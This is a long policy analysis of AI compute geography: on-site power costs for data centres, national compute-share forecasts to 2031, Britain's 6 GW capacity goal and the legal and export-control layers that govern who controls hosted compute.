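About 30% of planned American data centres expect to use on-site power, according to research that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. Most companies expect to switch to the grid later because on-site power usually costs more. Britain's Data Centre Covenant allows on-site power only until a site is connected to the grid.

There are four main kinds of equipment. Gas turbines work like jet engines that drive a generator. Those of 50 MW or more now take two to three years or longer to arrive, and the manufacturer GE Vernova has sold out through 2028. Smaller turbines arrive sooner but burn more gas for each unit of electricity. Piston engines that run on gas are smaller still, so a 100 MW site needs many of them, but it can keep running when one stops. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They pollute less than turbines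 and companies can often install them faster, but their high cost has kept them rare. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel but take up a lot of land.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, November 2026) compares solar panels with batteries, gas turbines with diesel backup, and an ordinary grid connection across the mainland United States. It models a hypothetical site with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips that needs up to 131 MW and must have power for 99% of the year.

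| Power source | Cost per kWh | Time until it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 5.5 cents in Houston, 18.5 in south-eastern California | 2.5 to 5 years |
| Gas turbines on site | 25 to 30 cents for 10–20 MW plants, much less for large ones | 4 years, or 3 if all goes well |
| Solar with batteries | 21 cents at a dry site in Colorado, 61 at a foggy one in California | 2 years |

The grid is usually the cheapest source of power, and solar with batteries is the quickest. Newkirk and colleagues compare them by adding the value of the computing lost before the site opens, at $2.40 per chip per hour, to the cost of each. An H100 and its share of the cooling use about 1 kWh per hour, so paying 27 cents for solar power in West Texas instead of 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston adds about 21 cents per hour. The value of one extra hour of computing therefore covers the added power cost of about 11 hours,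 and opening a year earlier covers about 11 years.

When the cost of lost computing was included, solar with batteries was the cheapest option at 85% of locations. The solar design used direct current throughout, which saves equipment and energy by avoiding conversions to alternating current. If gas plants took three years instead of four, solar was cheapest at about 55% of locations, gas at 35% and the grid at 9%.

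A value of $2.40 per chip-hour for lost time is probably too high for many developers. At that rate, a year's wait for 100,000 chips costs $2.1 billion, or $16 million per MW. The Carnegie model estimates $5.5 million per MW because it assumes that the owner of a delayed data center buys the chips later. The higher figure suits a company whose chips arrive on a fixed schedule whether or not the building has power. At the median location, the grid and solar cost the same when a chip-hour is worth $1.61. Scaling the $2.40 down to match the Carnegie figure gives about 80 cents, and at that value the grid would be cheaper than solar in most places.

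Rents have moved the other way. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 H100 chips rented for $2.74 an hour and were advertised at $3.53. The study also leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is, and any difficulty in acquiring land, which makes solar look better.

Newkirk and colleagues allow four years for a gas plant, while the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins and colleagues allows 18 months for on-site power in the United States. The estimates differ mostly because they assume different equipment. Newkirk and colleagues model full power plants with a 36-month wait for turbines, while the Carnegie paper assumes small turbines or piston engines.

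### What carries over to Britain and Europe

The solar result does not carry over to Britain. Cost depends mainly on the worst run of cloudy days, and even in Seattle, raising the share of hours with power from 90% to 99% cost more in panels and batteries than the extra computing was worth. British panels produce perhaps 3% of their maximum output in December. At that rate, supplying a constant 100 MW would take about 3.3 GW of panels, equal to a fifth of all the solar capacity Great Britain had at the end of 2024. Based on the study's land-use figure, they would cover about 56 square kilometres. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name Spain and Australia as better prospects.

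On-site gas generation is more practical. An engine that turns 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity uses 2.5 kWh of gas for each kWh it produces. If gas cost 4p per kWh, the fuel would cost 10p per kWh of electricity, well below the 25p that British industry pays for grid electricity, though the owner would also have to pay for engines, maintenance and spare units. Ofgem finds British gas prices close to the EU median, so on-site gas saves more in Britain than in countries with cheaper grid power.

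The saving shrinks when gas prices rise, because each extra penny on gas adds 2.5p to the cost of the electricity. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reported in October that the Iran war was keeping gas prices high and that household energy bills could rise by another quarter in January. A grid customer is partly shielded because wind, nuclear and imports sometimes set the price, but a site running on its own engines is fully exposed unless it has fixed its gas price in advance.

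Emissions rules add cost and time. A 100 MW site running on gas would release roughly 440,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Britain and the EU require combustion plants above 20 MW of fuel input to buy carbon allowances, and this site would use 250 MW. Every £10 per tonne on the carbon price would add about 0.5p per kWh to the cost of power. In England, a gas plant above 50 MW also normally needs national planning consent, and its operator needs an environmental permit covering pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. In the United States, OpenAI's Abilene site got its first turbine permit within two weeks, and the operators of the first Colossus site in Tennessee ran turbines before their air permits were issued.

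The site also needs a gas connection. A 100 MW site might be able to use an existing local pipeline, but a site with 1 GW of computers would burn about 3 GW of gas continuously, around 4% of what Britain uses. The larger site would have to be near a high-pressure pipeline with spare capacity, and it could have to wait for gas network upgrades instead of electricity ones.

On-site gas is therefore most useful as a bridge to a grid connection for British sites of roughly 100 MW to a few hundred MW. If engines let a 100 MW site open in three years instead of seven, the four years gained would be worth about $2 billion on the model's figures, far more than the equipment is likely to cost. A developer with a customer would have good reason to pay for it, but would have to secure planning consent, an environmental permit, a gas connection and the engines within those three years.

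## Forecasts: national shares of compute to 2031

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's known AI clusters, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. All other countries shared the remaining tenth. Germany, Japan and France, which have long run leading scientific supercomputers, had only marginal shares.

A newer method traces chips instead of clusters, using customs records and estimates of China's own production. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share at about 10%, which leaves about 18% for other countries. That 18% is weak evidence that middle powers are catching up, because the cluster database misses many small sites whose chips appear in customs records.

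Chips can also leave a country after they arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch thinks smuggling could explain the gap, so import data may overstate the compute that Malaysia hosts.

Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI compute, down from 6% or 7% in early 2025, according to Europe 2031. The Carnegie finding that Europe's major reported sites together had less compute than New Carlisle gives a rough check. New Carlisle had about 686,000 H100-equivalents until October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The world total had already passed 15 million in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Europe's major sites therefore had less than 5% of the total, though smaller sites would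 raise Europe's share.

### The Europe 2031 forecast

Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's future in AI, is based on a forecast that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW by 2031. In the forecast, growth slows from 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times, mainly because chipmakers cannot get enough extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips.

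As a check, the forecasters estimate that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, enough to make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. The forecast's 343 GW of new capacity would use 39% to 44% of that. This is physically possible, but phones, computers and other products need the same machines.

The forecasters estimated each region's share differently. For Europe, they built a database of existing and announced AI data centres of 10 MW or more, which gives about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031. China's share draws on unpublished work by another forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. The share for the rest of the world is a judgement based partly on gigawatt-scale announcements, and the United States' share is the remainder.

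| | United States | China | All other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Chips since 2022, by where they ended up | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| Europe 2031 forecast for 2031 | just under 70% | about 15% | about 16% |

The last row shows shares of gigawatts, and the others show shares of computing performance. The difference matters most for China, whose present share is about 11.5% in gigawatts but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less computing per watt. The 16% for all other countries is just over 5% for Europe plus 11% for everyone else.

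Europe's share rises to 8% in 2028 and then falls back. Part of that fall may come from the method, which counts announced sites. Developers have announced many of the sites due in 2028 but fewer of those due in 2031, so the count is lower for later years even if building does not slow.

France accounts for 37% of Europe's forecast total for 2031, or about 7.8 GW. Running constantly, that capacity would use about 68 TWh a year, three-quarters of France's net electricity exports in 2024. Norway and Germany come next, each with 9%, or 1.9 GW. Britain is not among the top three, so its forecast capacity is below about 1.9 GW. Even 1.9 GW would be roughly 0.5% of the world total and less than a third of the British government's 6 GW goal for 2030.

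### How far to trust it

The forecast assumes that developers will build most of what they have announced. Europe 2031 acknowledges that some projects will fail, but argues that plans not yet public would add capacity. If developers built only half of the 21 GW, Europe's share would be under 3%.

Announced projects have a poor record so far. In 2025, Epoch AI's cluster database rated as "likely" three gigawatt-scale projects in middle powers that were due by 2028: a 1 GW cluster in India, a 1 GW campus in France and a 3 GW site in South Korea. None of them was among the operating and half-built sites that Epoch charted in June 2026. Stargate UAE was, although the database didn't expect it to reach 1 GW until 2029. Epoch's coverage outside the United States is incomplete, but it is unlikely to have missed construction sites this large.

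Some announcements also contain inconsistent figures. Sesterce, a French cloud company, plans two data centres in eastern France, but Epoch noted that their stated power did not match their stated number of chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted planned clusters from Epoch's data and included smaller projects with no date in its 2030 total, so that total is higher than the developers' own schedules imply.

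The figure for the rest of the world looks optimistic. Eleven per cent of 373 GW is 41 GW, but the gigawatt-scale announcements that Europe 2031 counts there add up to less than 24 GW. Developers would have to build all of them and at least another 17 GW. Europe 2031 also mentions sites of several hundred megawatts in Australia, Malaysia and Japan, but closing the gap would take more than fifty sites of 300 MW.

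The world total is the least certain number. Under the forecast, the United States would have about 257 GW in 2031, roughly a third of its present peak electricity demand. EPRI and Epoch AI put American AI capacity at about 5 GW in mid-2025 and expected more than 50 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Both forecasts have American capacity growing roughly tenfold, so most of the gap between them comes from the starting point. Epoch's figures for world capacity at the start of 2026 range from "over 10 GW" for the chips it had counted to about 30 GW for data centres.

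This affects Europe's share because the European figure comes from adding up the capacity of sites, while the world figure comes from a forecast of chip production. If the world had only 150 GW in 2031, 21 GW of European sites would be 14% of it. But chips would then be scarcer and some of those sites would stand empty, so Europe's share would be lower than 14%.

### The 15% path

Europe 2031 also describes a future in which Europe decides in 2026 to aim for 15% of world compute, still well below its roughly 25% share of the world economy. Based on the forecast's world total, that would be 56 GW by 2031, 35 GW more than the default. Most of the extra capacity would open in 2030 and 2031 because large sites take years to build.

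The world would have no more compute in total, since chipmakers are already producing close to their maximum. Europe would take about nine percentage points from the United States, by attracting American companies and by using its place in the chip supply chain to get more American chips. China would lose about 1.5 points.

The extra 35 GW would cost about $1.3 trillion, including chips, at Epoch's estimate of $38 million per MW. Running constantly, 56 GW would also use almost as much electricity as France generates. Europe 2031 suggests putting the sites in the Nordic countries, France and Iberia, and on old industrial land in Germany and Poland. Those are sensible places, but no middle power had more than several hundred megawatts running at one site in 2026. The 15% path is more useful as a measure of the effort required than as a forecast.

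### Britain's 6 GW goal

In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, estimated that Britain would need at least 6 GW of "AI-capable" capacity by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. The October 2026 Budget made 6 GW of AI data centre capacity a goal.

Savills counted 1,803 MW of data centres running in early 2026. Developers added 191 MW in 2024 and 231 MW in 2025, both records. They delivered 48 MW in the first quarter of 2026, and another 66 MW was due by December, so the 2026 total should be about half of 2025's.

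That would leave Britain with about 1,870 MW at the end of 2026. To reach 6 GW four years later, developers would have to add about 1,030 MW a year, four and a half times the record. That rate assumes every existing data centre is fit for AI. If the 6 GW has to be new AI capacity, the rate rises to 1,500 MW a year, six and a half times the record. Savills found only 37 MW under construction for delivery in 2027, so that year will start slowly.

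Other estimates of British capacity in 2030 are higher than the recent building rate would suggest:

| Basis of the estimate | All data centres, 2030 |
|---|---|
| Developers repeat the 2025 record every year from 2027 | 2.8 GW |
| Savills: running, under construction and committed | 4.1 GW |
| Computer Weekly: running, plus projects with planning approval | 4.9 GW |
| NESO's central forecast | 5.2 GW (range 3.7–6.3) |
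| Computer Weekly: also counting projects without approval | about 6.2 GW |

NESO's 5.2 GW is a count of grid connections, which have to power cooling as well as computers. At 1.25 watts in total for each watt of computing, it would support about 4.2 GW of IT power, close to the Savills total. The Computer Weekly figures rely on planned completion dates, so a project due in 2030 would drop out of the 2030 figure if it slipped by a year.

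Savills also gives a headline pipeline of 13,500 MW, but this appears to include data centres already running, since its future projects total only 11,697 MW. Four-fifths of that is at an early stage, and 2% is under construction.

Meeting the goal would also be difficult because it would require far more capacity outside London. Savills expects London to have about 2,680 MW by 2030, so the rest of the country would need about 3,300 MW, about 20 times the 166 MW it had in early 2026.

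Britain will probably have 3 to 4 GW of data centres in total at the end of 2030, of which perhaps 1 to 1.5 GW will be AI sites. Most existing sites are poorly suited to AI. Computer Weekly estimates that 77% are smaller than 10 MW, which is too little for even 100 modern AI racks. The chance of 6 GW of AI capacity by the end of 2030 is around 2%, or perhaps 7% if any upgraded data centre counts.

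### How far the frontier moves during construction

If the record for a single site's power keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow by a factor of 2<sup>34/10</sup>, or 10.6, over the 34 months that the Carnegie model allows for a British site. A country that began a 1 GW site when the record was 1 GW would therefore open it when the record was about 10 GW.

The record for computing capacity doubles faster, every seven months, and would grow by a factor of 29 over the same period. Power is the better measure of the lag, though, because a new site would open with new chips. Chips should do about 2.75 times as much computing per watt by then, so a 29-fold increase in computing would take about 10.5 times as much power.

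Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW. If the trend continued from there, the largest site would reach about 13 GW in October 2029, 34 months from December 2026. Few people expect growth that fast. EPRI and Epoch doubted that even a 10 GW training run would be feasible by 2030, and the largest site under construction should have only 2,263 MW in May 2028. The table shows the effect of slower growth.

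| What limits the largest site | Growth over 34 months | Largest site, October 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: doubling every ten months | 10.6 times | 13 GW |
| Chip supply: it grows in line with chip sales | 4.9 times | 6 GW |
| Chip supply: it grows in line with Europe 2031's world total | 3.3 times | 4 GW |
| Regulation: a one-year freeze, then the old trend | 4.6 times | 6 GW |
| Finance: spending grows 25% a year | 1.9 times | 2.3 GW |

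The first chip-supply case uses sales figures from Epoch researcher Josh You, who found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Because chips are becoming more efficient, the electrical power they need grows by a factor of about 1.75 a year. The largest site has grown faster than that by taking a rising share of new chips, but that share cannot rise indefinitely.

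The second case uses the average growth in the Europe 2031 forecast, about 1.5 times a year over six years, or a doubling every 20 months. The plans that Epoch tracks imply nearly the same pace, with capacity growing from 1,246 MW to 2,263 MW in 17 months. Projects not yet started could speed up this growth, but planned projects can also shrink. In October, Epoch cut its projection for one of the largest sites it expected, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million.

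The finance case is illustrative and holds the cost per gigawatt constant. Epoch AI calculated that capital spending by the five hyperscalers was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which more growth requires borrowing or selling shares. In a separate study of Anthropic's building plans, Epoch concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The regulation case is also hypothetical, though planning disputes have already stopped one large American project, Digital Gateway in Virginia.

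A doubling time of about 20 months seems the most likely of these, which would put the largest site at about 4 GW in late 2029. A 1 GW British site would then have a quarter of its power. A seven-year wait for a grid connection would reduce that share, because even in the finance case the largest site's power would grow 4.8 times in seven years, to about 6 GW.

### Three steps to hosting a frontier model

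To host frontier training, a country needs a large enough site, the site must still be near the record size when it opens, and a developer must be willing to train its best model there. The table gives a probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. These probabilities are judgements from the evidence so far, and someone else could reasonably halve or double most of them.

| Step | Britain | UAE |
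|---|---|---|
| A site with 1 GW of IT power runs by the end of 2030 | 3% | 60% |
| By then, the site has at some point had a quarter of the largest site's power | 25% | 65% |
| A developer trains a frontier model there by the end of 2031 | 15% | 8% |
| All three | about 0.1% | about 3% |

**A gigawatt site.** Britain's largest data centre of any kind has 130 MW of IT power, according to Savills, and the one British AI site that Epoch AI lists, Google's at Waltham Cross near London, has 88 MW. Elsham Wolds is planned at 1 GW but should take until about 2037. Savills also doubts that very large British campuses will find many customers, because the leading developers are building theirs in the United States. Savills earns money from British property and so has a reason to be optimistic, which gives its doubt some weight. Most of the 3% is for a case in which ministers give an American company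 a former power station's grid connection in 2027 and it builds as fast as companies do in the United States.

The UAE is the best-placed middle power because it has money, a plan for 1 GW and a frontier developer, OpenAI, as the customer. Contractors finished the first 200 MW in about 18 months, during a war. If the remaining buildings open in mid-2028, the project has two and a half years to spare. The main risk is the government's reported plan to replace the single campus with sites across the country. Epoch generally treats buildings as one data centre if they are less than 10 km apart, so a dispersed network would not count as one. Iran could also attack the campus, and the chips need American export licences.

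Other countries could build a gigawatt site first. If France has a 35% chance of having one by the end of 2030 and Malaysia 15%, and the three outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one country succeeds is about 78%.

A 1 GW site has at least a quarter of the capacity of the largest site only while the largest is no bigger than 4 GW. If the capacity of the largest site doubles every ten months, it will pass 4 GW in spring 2028, before the UAE's 1 GW site is likely to open. If it doubles every 20 months, it will pass 4 GW around September 2029. A British site would almost certainly open in 2030, so it would reach a quarter of the largest site's capacity only if the American build-out slowed to something like the finance case. In June 2026 Epoch expected Stargate UAE to have 2.0 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, when the largest site would have 3.7 million, but that forecast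 assumed Stargate UAE would open earlier than now looks likely.

Malaysia, a middle power, already has a 473 MW campus at Nusajaya, with 38% of the power of Colossus 2. No developer has announced a frontier model trained there, which suggests that a large campus alone will not bring frontier training to a country.

Training a frontier model outside the United States and China has almost no precedent. Dror Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts training compute from Epoch AI's database of notable models, and those two countries account for nearly all of it. OpenAI is also due to have larger sites in the United States, including a share of Fairwater, so it would have little reason to do its largest training run in the Gulf. Even the whole of Stargate UAE might be too small. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use about 2.5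 million H100-equivalents, more than Stargate UAE is expected to have in early 2028.

Britain's figure for this step is higher because a company that had built a gigawatt site there by 2030, despite all the obstacles, would have had an unusual reason to do so, and frontier training is one of the likelier reasons. Google DeepMind's researchers are in London, and Britain is a safer place than the Gulf to keep a valuable model. But such a site is so unlikely that the higher figure barely changes the total.

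The table leaves out the possibility that a developer splits a training run across several sites. Including it might add a percentage point for the UAE, particularly if the UAE does spread its campus across the country. It would add less for Britain, because Britain's AI sites would probably have 1 to 1.5 GW in total in 2030, when the largest run may need 4 GW or more.

Satellite images of eight more buildings going up during 2027 would raise the estimated chance of a gigawatt site in the UAE to about 80%, while an official decision to spread the campus across several sites would cut it to about 20%. For Britain, the most useful sign would be a signed agreement to provide a gigawatt grid connection before 2030. None of the projects announced so far has one.

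## Ownership data: who controls hosted compute

If Stargate UAE reaches a gigawatt, the UAE will host it, OpenAI will use it, and its chips will have arrived under American licences. Location is only one of four layers of control over a data centre, along with ownership (including who runs the machines day to day), chip supply, and legal reach (which governments can give binding orders to the companies involved).

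### One site through four layers

The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud is much smaller and already running. It is one of 185 government-backed projects in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The site has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would draw about 8 MW.

The site is in the UAE, so Emirati law applies to it and the government could close it or cut its power. A department of the Abu Dhabi government sponsors and owns the project, and G42's subsidiary Core42 provides the underlying infrastructure, but the American company Oracle runs the cloud service. The chips are American too, so any expansion needs US government approval.

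The consultancy Deloitte, which is helping to set up the service, promises that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate. But Chatham House explains that the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities compel companies with headquarters in the United States to hand over data they store abroad, so they could order Oracle to hand over data kept in Abu Dhabi. Encryption would protect the data if only the Emirati government held the keys, but it would not stop Oracle from switching off the service.

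Two British sites come out differently.

| | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Isambard-AI, Bristol | Loughton, as first planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | UAE | Britain | Britain |
| Ownership | Emirati government; Oracle operates | British public money; University of Bristol operates | Nscale; Microsoft rents the capacity |
| Chip supply | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| American legal reach | Oracle and chip exports | chip exports and equipment suppliers | Microsoft and chip exports |

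### Who hosts, runs and supplies AI clouds

In October 2023, the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped the first three layers for public clouds, which rent computing to any customer. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, they used the websites of six American and Chinese cloud companies to list every cloud region, a cluster of linked data centres that customers can choose, and the Nvidia chips each one offered. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 of them with AI chips. Only nine offered the H100, then the newest, and eight of those were in the United States. Britain had two regions with older AI chips, and the UAE had none.

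Hawkins and colleagues later repeated the exercise with three European companies added. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, spread over 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. The EU had 27 of the regions, the United States 26 and China 22.

Sorting the same regions by operator changes the ranking. American companies ran 87 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. Non-European companies must therefore have run at least 21 of the EU's 27. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* puts the American share of the chips above 95%. Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers.

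The census cannot measure quantity, because cloud companies do not publish how many chips each region holds. A region with a few hundred chips counts as much as a giant campus, which is how the EU can appear level with the United States. The census is more useful for finding countries with no training chips, or none under a domestic operator. It found training chips in Britain but none under a British operator, although it left out smaller companies such as Nscale.

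Epoch AI tracks purchases of Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon chips and converts them into H100-equivalents using each chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic. By this count, the five American hyperscalers own 71% of the total. The other 29% includes Chinese companies and American ones such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, so owners in middle powers hold well under a quarter of the total. The figures cover who owns the chips but don't show where the chips are located.

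CITP's *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026) counted 348 operating sites and 117 operators. Ten groups hold about three-fifths of the capacity, and the largest include Vantage, Equinix and Digital Realty, all American. CITP concludes that a few global companies own or control almost all of the capacity, but this overstates its own figure, since smaller operators hold the other two-fifths. About 65% of the sites are shared buildings where tenants install their own servers, so a British-owned building may house American-owned chips, or the reverse. Nobody has published a map of Britain's AI chips by owner.

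### How far American law reaches

Richardson and colleagues estimated the fourth layer by weighting each of their 775 projects by its reported investment, a rough stand-in for computing capacity. American companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by value, and 56% by value among AI projects. Companies from the host country ran 11% by value.

Richardson and colleagues used an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. American companies run 48% of the 46% that is abroad, so the United States has a legal claim on 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%, of the world's capacity.

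That calculation treats every project with no known operator as outside American control, and those projects make up 36% of the value. If American companies ran the same share of them as of the rest, the total would be nearly 90%. The total could also be too high, because public sources cover Chinese data centres poorly and American companies run few of those. The data end in late 2024, before the largest Gulf and European announcements.

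A legal claim is weaker than control, but no middle power has a comparable claim on data centres abroad.

### Chip licences

The United States can block chip exports or attach conditions to chip sales. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers and barred the bottom tier altogether. The rule covered chips and the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. In the middle tier, only companies from top-tier countries could store those weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and moved to negotiating with individual countries.

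The UAE, for example, shut out Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia and Microsoft products, according to The Decoder. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips would draw about 68 MW, and it would take around 500,000 to use a full gigawatt. Licensing in instalments lets Washington check the UAE's conduct before each stage and keep its leverage as long as the campus is growing.

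A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, one of which includes the UAE, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. In these five added countries, US-headquartered buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American company can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, while a local or Singaporean competitor has to apply for one. DayOne, the Singaporean company behind the Nusajaya campus in Johor, would need licences for chips it bought itself, but perhaps not for chips that an American tenant installed there. The rule gives American companies an advantage in owning compute in countries that already depend on American chips.

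Britain, France, Canada and Japan are not on these lists, but the rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls, says the aim is to stop these companies from getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries. A British data centre with a large Chinese customer could therefore need American permission to buy its chips, even if Britain did not object to the customer.

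Export controls leave installed chips running, so a refusal of all further sales would hurt only gradually. A company that normally replaces a quarter of its chips every year could keep the old ones longer. But owners might lose repairs, spare parts and software updates sooner.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government used a faster method on 12 June 2026. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to switch both models off for all customers in order to comply. The company understood the government to be concerned about a way around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks, and it considered the problem minor.

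Chris McGuire told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the order came as a private letter from the Commerce Department. The order drew partly on the "deemed export" power, which treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology as an export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review considers the regulations a strained fit, partly because an export under them does not include potential access to something that does not yet exist, such as a model's future answers. Anthropic complied the same day, so these doubts did not delay the shutdown.

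S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been no review by other agencies and none was required. About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Tech Policy Press). Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

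Hosting compute would not have helped anyone keep these models. A Manchester hospital using Fable 5 through a London data centre would have lost access as quickly as one using a data centre in Virginia. The order made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test the model's safeguards before release. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers lost the best version for 19 days but could carry on with an older one.

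The episode is strong evidence that a few officials can cut off an ally in an afternoon, but only weak evidence that Washington would do so deliberately, since the order addressed one security concern and also hurt American customers. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the order turned the government's voluntary reviews of new models into licensing in practice. If so, users in middle powers will get the strongest American models only after American officials approve their release.

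### What governments own or fund

Britain's main public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. It ranked 11th among the world's listed supercomputers in November 2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. That ranking leaves out most commercial AI clusters, because their owners rarely submit them. New Carlisle had 686,000 H100-equivalents, about 126 times as many as Isambard-AI.

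The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* sets out plans to expand the AI Research Resource, the public pool that includes Isambard-AI, twentyfold by 2030. If the pool is now about the size of Isambard-AI, it would grow to about 109,000 H100-equivalents, spread over several machines. A single commercial site had more than that by the end of 2024, if the record for the largest site grew at its usual rate.

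In June 2026 the government announced a £750 million national AI supercomputer, due in 2030, which will use several types of chip. A separate £750 million will pay for a supercomputer in Edinburgh, mainly for general science. University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* reports that the government will also commit £150 million in advance to buying new chips for running models, which could help British designers such as Fractile and OLIX. The commitment is one of the few measures aimed at the chip layer, although factories abroad would almost certainly make the chips.

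Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to support start-ups and offers each successful company up to a million chip-hours on Isambard-AI. According to CNAS's index, SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter model for a South Korean government programme, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. That is 1.8 to 2.7 million chip-hours, so a full British award would cover roughly half of such a run. The largest commercial site in May 2026 could supply a million H100-hours in about 80 minutes.

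Canada announced a C$2 billion Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024. According to Chatham House, the strategy's main commitments include public supercomputers and a fund that helps users pay for computing. The EU wants to mobilise €20 billion in public and private money for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. The table converts these budgets into IT power at Epoch's $38 million per MW and compares the results with Colossus 2's 1,246 MW.

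| Programme | Budget | IT power it could buy | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer | up to £750 million | 27 MW | 2% |
| Canada's whole strategy | C$2 billion | 38 MW | 3% |
| Britain's whole Compute Roadmap | up to £2 billion | 71 MW | 6% |
| One EU gigafactory | €4 billion | 123 MW | 10% |

The gigafactory budget looks too small for its target of 100,000 GB300 chips. They would draw about 190 MW, so €4 billion would pay for fewer than two-thirds of them. At full size, a gigafactory would have about 250,000 H100-equivalents, a little over a third of New Carlisle's total. It would still be by far the largest publicly supported AI machine in Europe, and the only one on the list that could train a model within a few years of the frontier.

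Britain is outside the programme but could join individual consortia. CITP thinks Britain should align with EU rules on sustainability and on switching between cloud providers, but be more cautious about the strictest sovereignty rules, which could restrict the American companies that run a large share of British capacity.

### Sovereign in name only?

Critics argue that public machines on Nvidia chips are sovereign in name only. CNAS finds that national data centres only move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another, and that Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. Some of these projects are tiny, such as a French supercomputer extension with 112 AMD chips that draws 37 kW.

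Commercial "sovereign" services can deepen the problem. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* reviewed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they give customers more local control. But a government that builds on Nvidia's version would find it expensive to switch to AMD or Intel, and OpenAI's version improves local access to its models without giving customers control of the underlying systems, according to CIO Dive.

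In *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve* (2025), Aleks Turobov of Cambridge's Bennett School argues that who controls a system matters more than where its technology comes from, because a state that controls its data and infrastructure can audit the software its public services use and change suppliers. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* makes a narrower case for a small pool of public compute, just large enough to make a country's rules credible and its dependence reversible.

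The different speeds at which American measures take effect support the reply, at least for government services. An order to a model developer works within hours, and an order to a cloud operator could work almost as fast, but a ban on new chips takes years to do serious damage. A state that owns its machines, employs the people who run them and has already downloaded an open-weight model has removed the two fastest threats. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model the way Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5.

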